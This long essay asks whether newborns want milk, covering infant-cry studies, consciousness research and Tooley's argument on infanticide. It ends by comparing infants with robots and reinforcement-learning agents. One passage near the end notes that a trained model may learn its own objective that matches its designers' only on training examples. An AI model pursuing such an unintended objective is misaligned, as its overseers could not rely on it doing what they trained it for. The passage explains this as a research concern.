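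The ordinary cry of a baby who hasn't eaten for three hours fits Godfray's model more easily. She needs food more than she did an hour ago, and she stops crying once she is fed. However, the model only concerns why humans evolved to cry. A baby's cry can be an honest signal of need without her wanting to inform anybody, just as a chick's begging can fit Godfray's equations without the chick calculating anything.

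### Is there a distinct hunger cry?

Rousseau believed that a baby feels hunger, cold and tiredness as the same discomfort, and so has only one cry for all of them. Many twentieth-century researchers disagreed and described separate cries for birth, pain, hunger, pleasure and attention. Some early studies reported that mothers and trained nurses could tell these cries apart by sound alone.

The Dunstan Baby system, a commercial product, divides infants' sounds into five "words", including "neh" for hunger and "owh" for sleepiness. Researchers who trained computers on its recordings got excellent scores, but they had only 83 usable cries from 39 babies. Another study sorted 150 cries from a public collection into five types with 81 per cent accuracy, although the babies ranged from newborns to two-year-olds.

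Scores like these can be misleading if the researchers don't know which baby made which cry. If one baby supplied most of the hunger cries, a computer that had learned to recognise her voice would appear to have learned to recognise hunger.

To avoid this problem, Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues recorded 24 healthy babies at home in France for *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* (2023). They recorded each baby for 48 hours at a time, at up to four ages between 15 days and three and a half months, for a total of about 3,600 hours of sound. The parents logged each bout of crying, noting what they thought had caused it, what they tried and what finally worked.

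The researchers classified each cry by what had stopped it. If a feed ended the crying, they counted it as a hunger cry. This agreed with the parents' opinion 75 per cent of the time. After discarding noisy recordings and rare causes such as pain, they had 39,201 cries. About a third were for hunger and the rest were for isolation or discomfort.

They measured ten features of each cry, including its pitch, roughness and length, and used them to train a computer to classify cries. They tested it on cries from different recording sessions, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the background noise of a particular day. They also recruited adults online, about half of them parents. In one experiment, 146 people got to know a baby by rating dozens of its cries. In another, 102 people guessed the causes of 69 cries and learned the right answer after each one. Both groups then had to identify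 the causes of 30 new cries from the same baby.

| Task | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer: which of the 24 babies is crying | 28% | 4% |
| Computer: which of the four ages the baby is | 40% | 25% |
| Computer: which of the three causes | 36% | 33% |
| Computer: which cause, when told which baby it is | 43% | 33% |
| Computer: which cause, trained and tested on one baby | 38% | 33% |
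| Adults: which cause, after rating the baby's cries | 35% | 33% |
| Adults: which cause, after practice with the answers | 35% | 33% |

A cry therefore carries a fair amount of information about which baby is crying and some about her age, but almost none about whether she is hungry. Only one result for identifying causes, 43 per cent, looks better than chance, and guessing may partly explain it. Some babies cried from hunger more often than others, so a computer that could identify the baby could do better by guessing that baby's most common cause.

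Being a parent made no difference to the adults' scores. Women did slightly better than men after practice, but the difference came from women without children, who were more likely than men without children to have experience with babies.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers cut long bouts of crying into short pieces to remove noise, so the cries they analysed lasted less than a second on average. This would have removed any clue in the rhythm, such as the length of the pauses. The labels are also uncertain. A baby at the breast gets warmth and company as well as milk, so a feed may stop a cry of loneliness, which the researchers would then label as hunger. Mislabelled cries would make a real difference harder to find. But if hunger had a sound as distinctive as "neh", the researchers should still have detected some trace of it.

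Pain seems to be an exception. *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries* found that a baby's voice is less stable in cries of pain than in cries of discomfort, which makes it harder to tell which baby is crying. This supports the idea that the sound of a cry mainly reflects how distressed the baby is. Rousseau seems to have been right that a baby has one language, at least for everyday troubles, but his reason may have been wrong, because hunger and loneliness could feel different to a baby and still make her cry in the same way.

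When a mother says that her baby is crying for milk, she may judge the urgency from the sound, but she infers that the baby wants milk from the time since the last feed. This rules out one version of the claim that the newborn is asking for milk, in which the cry itself specifies what the baby wants. The baby might still be calling for help in general, just as a diner who shouts "Waiter!" is making a request even though the shout doesn't specify whether he wants the bill or more bread.

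### Does answering a cry encourage it?

In *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness*, Bell and Ainsworth (1972) observed 26 mothers and infants at home over the first year and found that babies whose mothers responded promptly and consistently came to cry less often and for less time. If milk rewards crying, we might expect prompt responses to make babies cry more. Bell and Ainsworth argued that by the end of the year, differences in how much babies cried reflected how their mothers had responded, not how irritable the babies were by nature. Picking the baby up was the most common response and the best way to end a cry, but responding promptly did more to reduce later crying.

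In *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?*, Hubbard and van IJzendoorn explain why the result mattered for theory. According to John Bowlby's attachment theory, crying evolved to keep a protective adult nearby and stops once the adult is there, so a quick response should reduce crying. According to reinforcement theory, a quick response should increase crying by rewarding it.

Bell and Ainsworth's evidence is hard to interpret because crying also affects how mothers respond. A mother can easily answer every cry if her baby seldom cries, but she will sometimes give up if her baby cries for hours. Prompt responses might then be followed by less crying only because quiet babies tend to stay quiet.

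Hubbard and van IJzendoorn repeated the study in the Netherlands with about twice as many families. They reported in 1991 that babies whose mothers more often ignored their crying in the first nine weeks cried less often in the next nine. A later report on 50 families, *Are infant crying and maternal responsiveness during the first year related to…*, found that babies cried about as often at 40 weeks as they did soon after birth, but for half as long each time. Babies may therefore learn to settle faster, or just grow out of long crying, whatever their mothers do.

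The Dutch researchers suggested that it may be best to respond at once to serious distress but to wait a little when a baby is only fussing, which gives her a chance to calm herself. This makes sense if crying is a graded signal, because a parent who responds the same way to every cry ignores most of the information in it.

Ayten Bilgin and Dieter Wolke (2020) followed 178 infants in Britain and asked mothers whether they ever left their babies to "cry it out". Babies whose mothers had left them to cry a few times soon after birth, or often at three months, cried for less time at 18 months. Bilgin and Wolke found no sign of harm to the babies' attachment or behaviour. But the mothers reported both their own responses and how much their babies cried, and a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. None of these studies assigned mothers to respond quickly or slowly, so they cannot show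 that the response caused the change.

Reinforcement theory could also explain either result. A mother who comes at the first whimper rewards whimpering, while one who waits for a scream rewards screaming. The first mother's baby may cry less in total but have learned just as much about what brings her mother. Lotem and Winkler (2004), in *Can reinforcement learning explain variation in early infant crying?*, propose that infants do adjust their crying to how their parents respond, and that colic is an unfortunate by-product of this generally useful learning. Total crying time is a poor test of their idea. A better test would be whether a baby cries differently when she has reason to expect somebody.

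### Quieting at the sound of footsteps

In their first months, many babies begin to calm down before anyone has touched or fed them. Marcy Gekoski, Carolyn Rovee-Collier and a colleague (1983) followed infants as they grew and found that, when distressed, they became more likely to stop crying when they saw or heard their carer coming. Michael Lamb and Catherine Malkin (1986) found a similar development over the first six months. Some of their infants also protested if an adult approached but didn't pick them up.

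A hungry baby who goes quiet at the sound of footsteps is still hungry, so her crying can't depend only on a shortage of energy. She has learned that footsteps come before relief. Her protests when no one picks her up suggest that she expected to be held soon and noticed that she wasn't. This is hard to explain if crying is still a simple reflex of distress, although conditioning can attach a reflex to new triggers and might do the same for calming.

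However, babies who fall quiet at footsteps have only part of the knowledge they would need to call their mothers by crying. They have learned that footsteps lead to milk, but they may not know that crying leads to footsteps. Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound came before food, but they did nothing to produce the sound. To show that a baby cries in order to bring her mother, an experimenter would need to change the link between the crying and the mother's arrival. If the mother came at regular times whether or not the baby cried, a baby who cried to bring her should gradually stop, while a baby who cried purely from distress should not.

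### From crying to asking

In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Bates and her Italian colleagues Luigia Camaioni and Virginia Volterra tried to find out when infants begin to communicate on purpose. They used a distinction from the philosophy of language between the effect an utterance has on a listener and what the speaker is doing in making it. A newborn's cry affects the adults who hear it, but this doesn't show that she means it to. Adults still treat the cry as a request from the first day, and Lacan thought this was how need turns into demand.

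Bates proposed several signs that an infant means to communicate. The infant looks back and forth between the thing she wants and the adult, as if checking whether the adult has noticed. She keeps signalling until she gets the result or has clearly failed. If one signal doesn't work, she makes it stronger or tries another. Her signals may also become shorter or more stylised. For example, a grab at the air may become a brief opening and closing of the hand, which can't grasp an object but is an effective signal to a parent. These signs usually appear together from about nine or ten months.

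Carlotta, one of the infants studied, was about a year old and sitting outside the kitchen when she looked at her mother and called out. When her mother came, Carlotta twisted round to look at the kitchen. Her mother carried her in, and Carlotta pointed to the sink. Her mother gave her a glass of water, which she drank eagerly. Carlotta had changed her signal from a call to a look to a point to suit what her mother had done so far, which a fixed response to thirst would not do.

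By this standard, Rousseau was wrong to call a baby's first tears requests. They express distress, which evolution has made effective and adults treat as a request. Crying becomes a request months later, at around the age when a baby might cry and look at her mother while reaching for something too far away. By then she may also have learned that crying works every time, which worried Rousseau, but what he called a command may be just a request from a child who has never been refused.

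Some of Bates's signs are more convincing than others. Persistence is weak evidence, because frustration can make infants repeat a habit more vigorously, as Lewis's infants may have done when the string stopped working. Looking at the adult could also be a habit, if babies who make eye contact get a response sooner. Changing to a different signal is better evidence, especially if the new signal suits the way the first one failed. The signs could also appear later than the first requests. If a six-month-old alone in her cot cried to bring someone from another room, a test based on where she looks wouldn't detect it, because she would have nobody to look at.

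Even Carlotta may have been using her mother only to get water, as a person uses a tap, without wanting her to understand anything. Roberta Golinkoff watched infants of about 12 to 18 months at lunch with their mothers to see what the infants did when they were misunderstood. They often rejected the mother's wrong guess and tried again with a different sound or gesture. This shows skill in communicating, but an infant who wanted juice and was handed a biscuit would have reason to try again even if she cared only about getting the juice, not about being understood.

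Helen Shwe and Ellen Markman (1997) tested whether children aged two and a half want to be understood as well as to get what they ask for. A child asked an adult for a toy, and sometimes the adult handed over the right toy but said she thought the child had asked for a different one. Even after getting the right toy, children were more likely to repeat or clarify their request when the adult had misunderstood than when she had understood. A child who cared only about the toy would have had no reason to do this, so the children also wanted the adult to know which toy they had meant.

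## Whether a newborn feels hunger, and what its wants count for morally

Rooting, sucking and crying don't by themselves show that a newborn feels hunger, because hunger can affect behaviour without being felt, as it seems to do in sleeping newborns. Adults could learn from a newborn's cry that she is short of energy even if she felt nothing. Whether she feels hunger matters to the dispute about desire, since on Matthen's account someone who feels no hunger isn't hungry. It also matters morally, because a baby who feels her hunger can suffer from it.

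To feel hunger in this sense, a baby only has to have an experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be her at that moment. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. She doesn't have to know that she is having the experience, or that it is hunger.

### Faces without a cortex

In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put sweet, sour and bitter liquids into the mouths of newborns, some of whom had not yet had their first feed. Sugar relaxed their faces and made them lick and suck, sometimes with what looked like a smile. Bitter liquids made them gape and push out their tongues. Steiner saw the same facial expressions in a few infants born without a working cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain that many theories treat as the basis of conscious experience.

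*Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities of gustatory stimuli* describes a stricter study of healthy babies. Researchers filmed 23 newborns tasting water, sugar solution, and the bitter substances urea and quinine. The people who coded the films did not know which liquid a baby had tasted. Some facial movements occurred with every liquid, but others consistently accompanied one kind of taste, and stronger solutions produced these more often.

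The faces therefore depend on the taste and its strength, but Steiner's observation leaves open whether they express pleasure. If experience requires a cortex, infants can make these faces without feeling anything, so a healthy newborn's smile at sugar is poor evidence of pleasure. If the faces do express pleasure, an infant can feel pleasure without a cortex.

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, defends the second possibility. He argues that the upper brainstem, which is much older than the cortex, can support basic experience. In his view, it combines information about the animal's surroundings, bodily needs and possible actions so that the animal can select one action at a time. Matthen similarly argues that animals need desires because they have to choose between activities such as eating and hiding. If Merker is right, hunger should be among the simplest experiences,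 since bodily needs are among the things the brainstem tracks.

Some of his evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who removed large pieces of cortex from patients with epilepsy under local anaesthetic and talked to them during the operations. The patients stayed conscious throughout. But they still had much of their cortex, so this shows only that they could stay conscious without the parts the surgeons removed.

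Children with hydranencephaly provide a more direct test. Most of their cerebral hemispheres are missing, and fluid fills the space. Merker read more than 26,000 emails from a support group for their families and carers, and in 2004 he spent a week with five of the families. The children, aged ten months to five years, smiled and laughed, fussed when they disliked something, and responded differently to familiar people. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, much as babies in the mobile experiments did to move a mobile.

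Children with hydranencephaly often have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. Merker replies that the remaining cortex often includes visual areas but rarely auditory ones, yet the children generally hear better than they see. But his evidence comes mostly from parents' reports and his own impressions, and none of the children he met was a newborn. His article's more useful point here is that babies with the condition may have no obvious symptoms at first, and doctors sometimes don't discover it for months. Much of what a healthy newborn does therefore probably doesn't require a cortex, whether or not it involves feeling.

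In a commentary on Merker's article, the neurobiologist John Schlag agreed that consciousness need not depend on the cortex but warned against inferring it from behaviour. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when made to guess, they can often tell whether an object is there, and sometimes its size or orientation. This condition, called blindsight, shows that people can respond to things without consciously seeing them. But it does not show that the brainstem can't support experience, since seeing may depend on the cortex in a way that hunger does not.

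Another commentator, Anil Seth, doubted that the brainstem alone could produce the varied and unified activity he thinks rich experience requires. But a newborn's hunger might not be a rich experience. The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* accepts that children with hydranencephaly are awake and express emotions, but asks whether they have experiences. It suggests checking whether their sleep has phases like those of dreaming and dreamless sleep. Such phases would be weak evidence of experience, because the brainstem could produce them without any dreams.

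Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, go further than Merker in treating feeling as the basis of consciousness. They include hunger, pain and discomfort from heat or cold among the feelings by which an animal regulates its body. Their theory gives a central role to the periaqueductal grey, a small region of the upper brainstem. Extensive damage there removes nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several mammals and in rare human cases. Because the brainstem's structure is largely complete by full-term birth, they think simple feeling may begin in the last three months of pregnancy.

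The effects of brainstem damage show that the brainstem is important for feeling, but not that it is enough to produce it, just as a power cut turns off a television even though the power station doesn't make the programmes. The case that the brainstem can produce feeling is stronger because it doesn't rest only on newborns' behaviour, but it doesn't establish that newborns feel hunger.

### Liking sugar, wanting milk and calming down

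Even if a newborn's smile at sugar reflects pleasure, it doesn't show that she wants more. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated wanting from liking by studying rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other, stopped eating and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their mouths. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the brain made rats eat more without making them react as if the food tasted better.

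Berridge often puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because he thinks both can occur unconsciously. In one experiment he ran with Piotr Winkielman and Julie Wilbarger, thirsty adults drank more after seeing happy faces shown too briefly to notice, although they reported no change in how they felt. So a newborn's face could show that her brain responds to sugar as a reward without showing that she consciously feels pleasure.

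Around 1990, Elliott Blass and his colleagues tested whether sugar could calm human newborns by giving small amounts of sugar solution to crying babies one to three days old. The babies quickly stopped crying and stayed calm for some minutes afterwards. Water had much less effect. In a further study, babies who drank two millilitres of sugar solution before a heel prick cried about half as much as babies who drank water.

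Such small amounts of sugar provide little energy, so the taste must have calmed the babies before their bodies could recover from any deficit. The brain's own opioids seem to be involved, because drugs that block opioids prevent the same effect in rat pups. Sugar didn't calm newborns whose mothers had taken methadone, an opioid, during pregnancy.

This is better evidence of pleasure than a facial expression, because sugar affects the baby's whole state and can compete with pain. But sugar may only suppress crying. In 2010, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues gave newborns sugar solution or water before a heel prick. Sugar reduced the facial signs of pain but not the brain activity the researchers used to measure the pain response. That activity might not reflect how unpleasant the prick felt, so the result doesn't prove that the babies were still suffering. But it does mean that a quiet baby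 may still be uncomfortable, and that a baby who calms down after tasting sugar may still be hungry.

Some philosophers think that pleasure involves desire. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake. The sting of alcohol on a wound doesn't qualify if someone wants it only because it means the alcohol is working. On this theory, a newborn who enjoys sugar has at least one desire, to be tasting it, though this is much less than wanting milk when there is none in her mouth.

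Heathwood uses "desire" to mean favouring something, which needn't involve trying to get it. Berridge's rats aren't a counterexample to his view, since they might have favoured the taste of sugar without being motivated to eat. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. A newborn who cannot imagine milk seems to lack this disposition, however much she enjoys a feed. Smithies argues that his theory can allow for desires in animals, and a similar argument might work for babies.

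### The case for consciousness at birth

Sugar can give a newborn conscious pleasure only if she is conscious. Ned Block holds that newborns are conscious, Peter Carruthers denied it, and Jesse Prinz raised doubts about whether we can ever know (Passos-Ferreira, 2023, *Are Infants Conscious?*). Carruthers's theory required a conscious creature to be able to think about its own mental states, which newborns presumably cannot do.

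*Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), a review led by the philosopher Tim Bayne, compares early and late views of when consciousness begins. Late views hold that consciousness requires abilities that children are unlikely to have before their first birthday. Early views hold that it is likely to begin around birth or in the last three months of pregnancy. The review favours an early view, and *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, by a member of the same team, reports evidence of some form of experience by birth.

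Newborns could be conscious even if consciousness requires the cortex and not just the brainstem. According to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, connections between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, form around week 25 of pregnancy. Newborns therefore have at least some of the connections that cortex-based theories usually require.

Researchers also look in babies for patterns of brain activity that they associate with conscious perception in adults. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a test that uses groups of tones. For example, a baby might repeatedly hear three low tones followed by a high one, and then hear four low tones. The four tones are identical, but the group breaks the pattern set by the earlier ones. Newborns respond to such changes with activity resembling one of the adult patterns, an electrical wave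 called the P300.

Scientific American reports a related study of 80 children aged 5, 12 or 15 months, who saw faces for different lengths of time among patterns that made the faces hard to detect. A late brain response appeared in all three age groups, but it was slower than in adults and weakest at five months. The slow response might reflect slow conscious perception or unconscious processing in an immature brain. Scientists learned what these responses mean by testing adults who could say what they had noticed. Babies can't do that, so scientists can't confirm in the same way that the responses mean the same thing in them.

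Behaviour is also uncertain evidence of awareness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that newborns prefer their mothers' voices and distinguish their own crying, but that perception and learning can occur without awareness. It recommends combining behavioural and neural evidence, which is sensible, but several weak signs are strong evidence together only if they don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption about babies.

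Passos-Ferreira argues in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* that the weight of the evidence favours consciousness at birth. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) report answers from 247 people attending two conferences. Seventy-five per cent thought newborns were typically conscious, 9 per cent thought they were not, and the rest were undecided or gave another answer. Among neuroscientists, 66 per cent answered yes, compared with 83 per cent of philosophers.

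When asked what kinds of experience newborns have, 87 per cent of the survey's respondents chose sensory experience, and 87 per cent chose affective experience, which includes pleasure and distress. Only 35 per cent chose the experience of agency, so many respondents thought that a baby could feel distress without feeling that she was doing something about it. The survey measures opinion, and only about a fifth of the people registered for the conferences replied. Among those who did, the usual view is now that babies are conscious at birth.

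None of the tests described here measured hunger. A baby could consciously hear tones and still not feel a shortage of energy. But if she is conscious of anything, hunger is a good candidate, because it can wake her and make her cry for a long time. A hungry newborn therefore probably feels distress. It is much less clear whether hunger feels different to her from being cold or lonely.

### Tooley's argument about the right to life

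The philosopher Michael Tooley used limits on what newborns can desire to argue about killing them. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, reasons as follows:

1. A being has a right to something only if it is a subject of experiences and can desire that thing. If it does desire the thing, others have an obligation, which stronger reasons can outweigh, not to deprive it of the thing.
2. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
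3. To desire that something be so, a being must understand it and therefore have the concepts involved.
4. A being can therefore desire to go on existing as a subject of experiences only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time and believes that it is such a self.
5. Newborns have no such concept.

Tooley concludes that newborns have no right to life and that killing them shortly after birth can be morally acceptable. Most people find this abhorrent. Tooley suspects that their reaction reflects a taboo, but someone who is sure the conclusion is false can reasonably reject one of his premises.

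Tooley supports the link between rights and desires by pointing out that if you ask someone to destroy your property, they don't violate your rights by doing it. But this may only show that people can give up their rights. Perhaps others must leave your property alone unless you tell them otherwise, whether or not you have any desire about it. On that account, a newborn can have rights to things she cannot want, because she has not given those rights up.

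Tooley allows some exceptions. A person who is asleep, temporarily depressed or indoctrinated may not want to live, but killing him still violates his right to life if he would otherwise want to live. The person must still have the concepts that this desire requires. Tooley also considers a child who inherits an estate but cannot understand what an estate is. He says the child will have a right to it later, and nobody else has a right to it in the meantime.

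This reply could also explain why it would be wrong to blind a newborn painlessly, although she has no concept of her future sight. The older child would have a complaint about what someone did to her as a baby, but if someone kills the newborn, there will be no older child to complain. Tooley can therefore condemn the blinding without giving up his claim about killing, though it is odd that killing the newborn, which deprives her of more, would leave nobody with a complaint.

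The requirement that desires involve concepts causes more trouble. Tooley thinks that torturing a newborn kitten is seriously wrong even though killing it is not. A kitten can want a painful sensation to stop without a concept of a continuing self, as long as it has a concept of the sensation. But Hawkins reports that even on permissive accounts, babies have no concepts before three months. If that is right, a newborn can't desire that her pain stop, and on Tooley's analysis she has no right to be spared it. Since torturing a newborn plainly wrongs her, either desires don't always require concepts or rights don't always require desires.

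Under the first option, a newborn could desire relief from pain without desiring to go on living. The second would remove Tooley's reason for denying her a right to life, although it wouldn't show that she has one.

Tooley's claim that newborns lack a concept of a continuing self is better supported. He relied on everyday observation and admitted that finding out when children acquire the concept might take subtle experiments. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 49 per cent thought self-consciousness begins after six months, and only 13 per cent put it at or before birth. A newborn who distinguishes her own cry from another baby's may have some sense of her body, but she could have that without any idea that she will still exist tomorrow. In a summary of his argument, Tooley calls his conclusion about infants tentative because research on brain development could change it.

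### Potential, need and distress

Tooley argues that a newborn's potential to acquire a concept of herself, if people look after her, can't give her a right to life. He imagines a chemical that would make a kitten grow into a cat with a mind like an adult human's. He thinks it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten rather than inject it. He also thinks that stopping such a development is no worse than declining to start it, if the motives are the same and little effort is involved. He concludes that it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that had accidentally received the injection but not yet changed, and he reasons the same way about a baby.

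A critic can reject the comparison between stopping and not starting, because the injected kitten already has a future that killing would take away and the other kitten had none. In 1989 the philosopher Don Marquis argued that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. A newborn can lose such a future without wanting it or being able to think about it. Marquis used the same argument against most abortions, so people who accept it for newborns have to consider how much earlier it applies.

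Warren (1989) argues that social relationships are part of the foundation of moral rights. A newborn already has such relationships, since other people hold her, feed her and respond to her cries. But a baby abandoned by everyone would still seem to have a claim on anyone who found her, so relationships can't be the only basis for that claim.

Need is a more direct basis for a claim to milk. David Wiggins argued that, in the strongest sense, a person needs something if she will be harmed without it however things might realistically turn out. A diabetic can need insulin without having heard of it, and a newborn needs milk in the same way.

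Harry Frankfurt argued that, other things being equal, meeting one person's need should come before satisfying another's mere desire. He distinguished needs that depend on what someone wants from needs that do not. A collector may need one more stamp to complete a set, but only because he wants to complete it. A baby will be harmed without milk whether or not she wants it, so her need has a stronger claim to priority than his.

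Houseplants also need water, but few people think they have a moral claim to it. Need can help determine what we owe a newborn, but we must have another reason to think we owe her anything. Her capacity to suffer, her future and her relationships with other people could each be that reason without showing that she has desires.

Felt distress is a useful basis for moral concern because many people already accept it as a reason to help animals as well as babies. Doctors once operated on infants without general anaesthesia, and Psyche's *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?* suggests that they either gave too much weight to the risk of breathing problems or ignored the infants' suffering. Merker reports that parents of children with hydranencephaly still met with surprise when they asked for pain relief during invasive procedures. When relief is safe and doctors are unsure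 whether a child is suffering, withholding it risks more harm than giving it.

But distress can't be the whole basis of a newborn's claim to milk. Suppose a hospital sedates a newborn so that she feels no hunger or distress, then lets her go without milk long enough to harm her. On Tooley's analysis, she has a right to the milk only if she would desire it when awake, so his answer depends on which theory of hunger is correct. On a need-based account, the hospital must feed her because going without milk will harm her, even if she has never wanted anything.

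## How goals get into an infant and into an artificial agent

A newborn's need for milk comes from having a body that uses energy, and nobody chose it for her. Artificial agents get their goals from the people who build, train or instruct them. The comparison is useful because researchers must infer much of what a baby starts with, whereas a robot's designers can list everything it has before it learns anything.

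Evolution has given the infant bodily variables to regulate, such as stored energy and temperature. It has also given her a few behaviours, such as rooting, sucking and crying, and made certain experiences rewarding, probably including sweet tastes and warmth. Learning builds on these, so she comes to recognise the sound of footsteps, and by her first birthday she may point at the sink when she wants water.

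An artificial agent can get goals in several ways. In reinforcement learning, designers write a rule that turns events into a number, the reward, and the agent learns to get more of it. Developers train a large language model to predict how a passage of text continues, then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. A user can also tell a system what to do. An instruction normally lasts for one task, but the effects of training stay in the model.

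A system can learn a goal that differs from what its designers rewarded. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model which plans its answers may have its own objective, which only has to agree with the designers' objective on the training examples. Similarly, a program that has learned to call white animals dogs can do well on its training pictures and fail on others. Humans show this mismatch too. Evolution favoured people who left more offspring, but people act for pleasure, love and curiosity. A baby will also suck a dummy, even though it gives her no milk.

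### Separate machines for separate needs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that an infant's mind starts as a set of simple and nearly separate machines, one for each need. In *Infant Emotions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he cites as evidence how suddenly babies switch from contented smiles to shrieks of hunger. Young children usually seem to be in one definite state, such as hunger, sleepiness or play. Older children's moods change less abruptly, and their faces suggest that several things are going on at once.

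Minsky considers two explanations. One machine might take control and shut down the others, or they might all keep running while only one at a time can affect behavior. He thinks the second arrangement would be more efficient, because each machine would be ready to take over in an emergency. This arrangement requires a mechanism he calls cross-exclusion, which magnifies small differences between competing needs. A baby who is slightly hungrier than she is tired would then behave as if she were only hungry.

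Minsky suggests that this helps parents, who would find a mixture of feelings much harder to interpret. It would also explain why babies shriek when an adult would merely frown. He guesses that adults find the shriek so hard to ignore because it activates what remains of the machines that once made them cry.

The recordings by Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues count against part of Minsky's account. If cross-exclusion made it clear which need had priority, hunger cries should sound different from cries of loneliness or discomfort, but they hardly do. His account works better for how urgent a need is than for which need it is. Sudden changes of mood are also weak evidence for separate machines, since a single state of distress could produce them if the baby started crying whenever its distress passed a certain level.

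### A robot that babbles for a cookie

Designers can build the arrangement Minsky described into a robot. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) took the relationship between a child and a caregiver as their model. They used a simulated robot called Reachy, which appears on a laptop screen and can move its arms, head and antennae.

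Reachy has three variables, for thirst, hunger and curiosity. Each has a set point of 0.5 and falls as time passes, curiosity fastest and hunger slowest. If Reachy receives nothing for five time steps, the levels are about 0.30 for thirst, 0.33 for hunger and 0.27 for curiosity. Curiosity is then furthest below its set point, so Reachy acts on curiosity alone, much as cross-exclusion would require.

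Reachy acts by saying "bada", "paba" or "wada", which mean nothing at first. The person at the keyboard hears the sound and offers Reachy a drink, a cookie or a teddy (the teddy satisfies curiosity). Reachy gets a reward of 1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one. It learns from these rewards which sound to make for each need, while the person tries to learn which object each sound refers to. Any pairing of sounds and objects works, as long as Reachy and the person settle on the same one.

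After a wrong guess, Reachy looks down, lowers its antennae and beeps sadly. After a right guess, it beeps cheerfully and makes one of three gestures. In half the conditions, each need had its own gesture, so a person who correctly offered the cookie always saw the same movement. In the other half, the gesture was random. The researchers also varied how Reachy chose its sounds. It either always used the sound that had worked best so far, or explored by picking a sound at random a tenth of the time.

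Twenty-eight adults completed all four conditions, with 25 trials in each. The researchers dropped the first trial of each condition and averaged the rewards within each of three blocks of eight. The reward on each trial was either 1 or −1, so these averages convert into the share of correct choices.

| Gesture after a right choice | Reachy's choice of sound | Correct, trials 2–9 | Correct, trials 10–17 | Correct, trials 18–25 |
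|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each need | Best so far | 45% | 59% | 74% |
| One for each need | Sometimes random | 40% | 59% | 65% |
| Random | Best so far | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| Random | Sometimes random | 48% | 58% | 63% |

In the last block, people chose correctly 69 per cent of the time when each need had its own gesture and 61 per cent when the gestures were random, a statistically significant difference. The preprint gives the test statistic as 0.488, which can't be right. A digit is probably missing, since 6.488 would fit both the reported probability and the size of the effect.

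According to the abstract, exploring also improved learning, but by the last block it had made no significant difference. With random gestures, performance improved significantly over the three blocks only when Reachy explored. This is weak evidence that exploring helped, because the researchers did not show that the rates of improvement with and without exploring differed.

People could also have beaten chance without learning any of the sounds. According to the published equations, a need returns to its set point once someone meets it, so the other two needs are then always more urgent. After a success, a person who never offered the same object again on the next turn would be choosing between two objects instead of three. This may be one reason why people were already right 40 to 50 per cent of the time in the first block. The strategy doesn't explain the advantage of distinct gestures,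 because it was available in every condition.

Reachy's partners learned what its sounds referred to, which the adults tested by Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues could hardly do with a real baby's cries. The task is easier with Reachy because its designers gave it three separate sounds to assign to its three needs.

A baby's cry also works on the first day, because adults are already inclined to respond to it, whereas Reachy's babble has no effect until a person learns to interpret it. In this respect Reachy is more like a one-year-old whose family has learned that "ba" means her bottle. If nobody understands a baby, she keeps crying, gets louder and eventually comes to harm, but Reachy makes one sound per trial, and its hunger is a number that can stay low forever without damaging anything. One participant still reported feeling guilty towards Reachy when doing badly, so people can respond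 to signals of need even from a machine that cannot be hurt.

### Built-in needs and learned missions

Reachy learned how to signal for a goal its designers had fixed. A robot that has to be useful in many homes must also be able to acquire new aims. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for this. They start from the concern that robots which explore out of curiosity may waste time on whatever surprises them, or search through someone's bag.

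In the framework, a purpose is what a person wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot represents this purpose internally as a "desire", which has to be general enough to apply anywhere. In a particular kitchen, the desire becomes a goal, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case.

Baldassarre and colleagues divide desires by origin. A "need" is a desire the designer hardwires, such as keeping the battery charged, and a "mission" is one the robot learns, usually from its user. In the ordinary sense of the word, however, a baby needs milk whether or not she desires it. The researchers also count a reflex for avoiding obstacles as a need. By that standard the rooting reflex would be a desire too, which would settle the dispute about newborns by definition.

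Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imagined robot. Reaching the charger is worth 1 minus the battery level, so it is worth 0.7 when the battery is at 0.3. Reaching a person who smiles is worth 1. By exploring, the robot learns that people smile at it during the day but not when they are asleep at night. The user then gives it a mission to visit people during the day, which is worth another 1. The robot still visits them at night as well, because night visits carry no penalty. The user therefore adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for charging at night, so a robot that charges but also wakes somebody scores −9.

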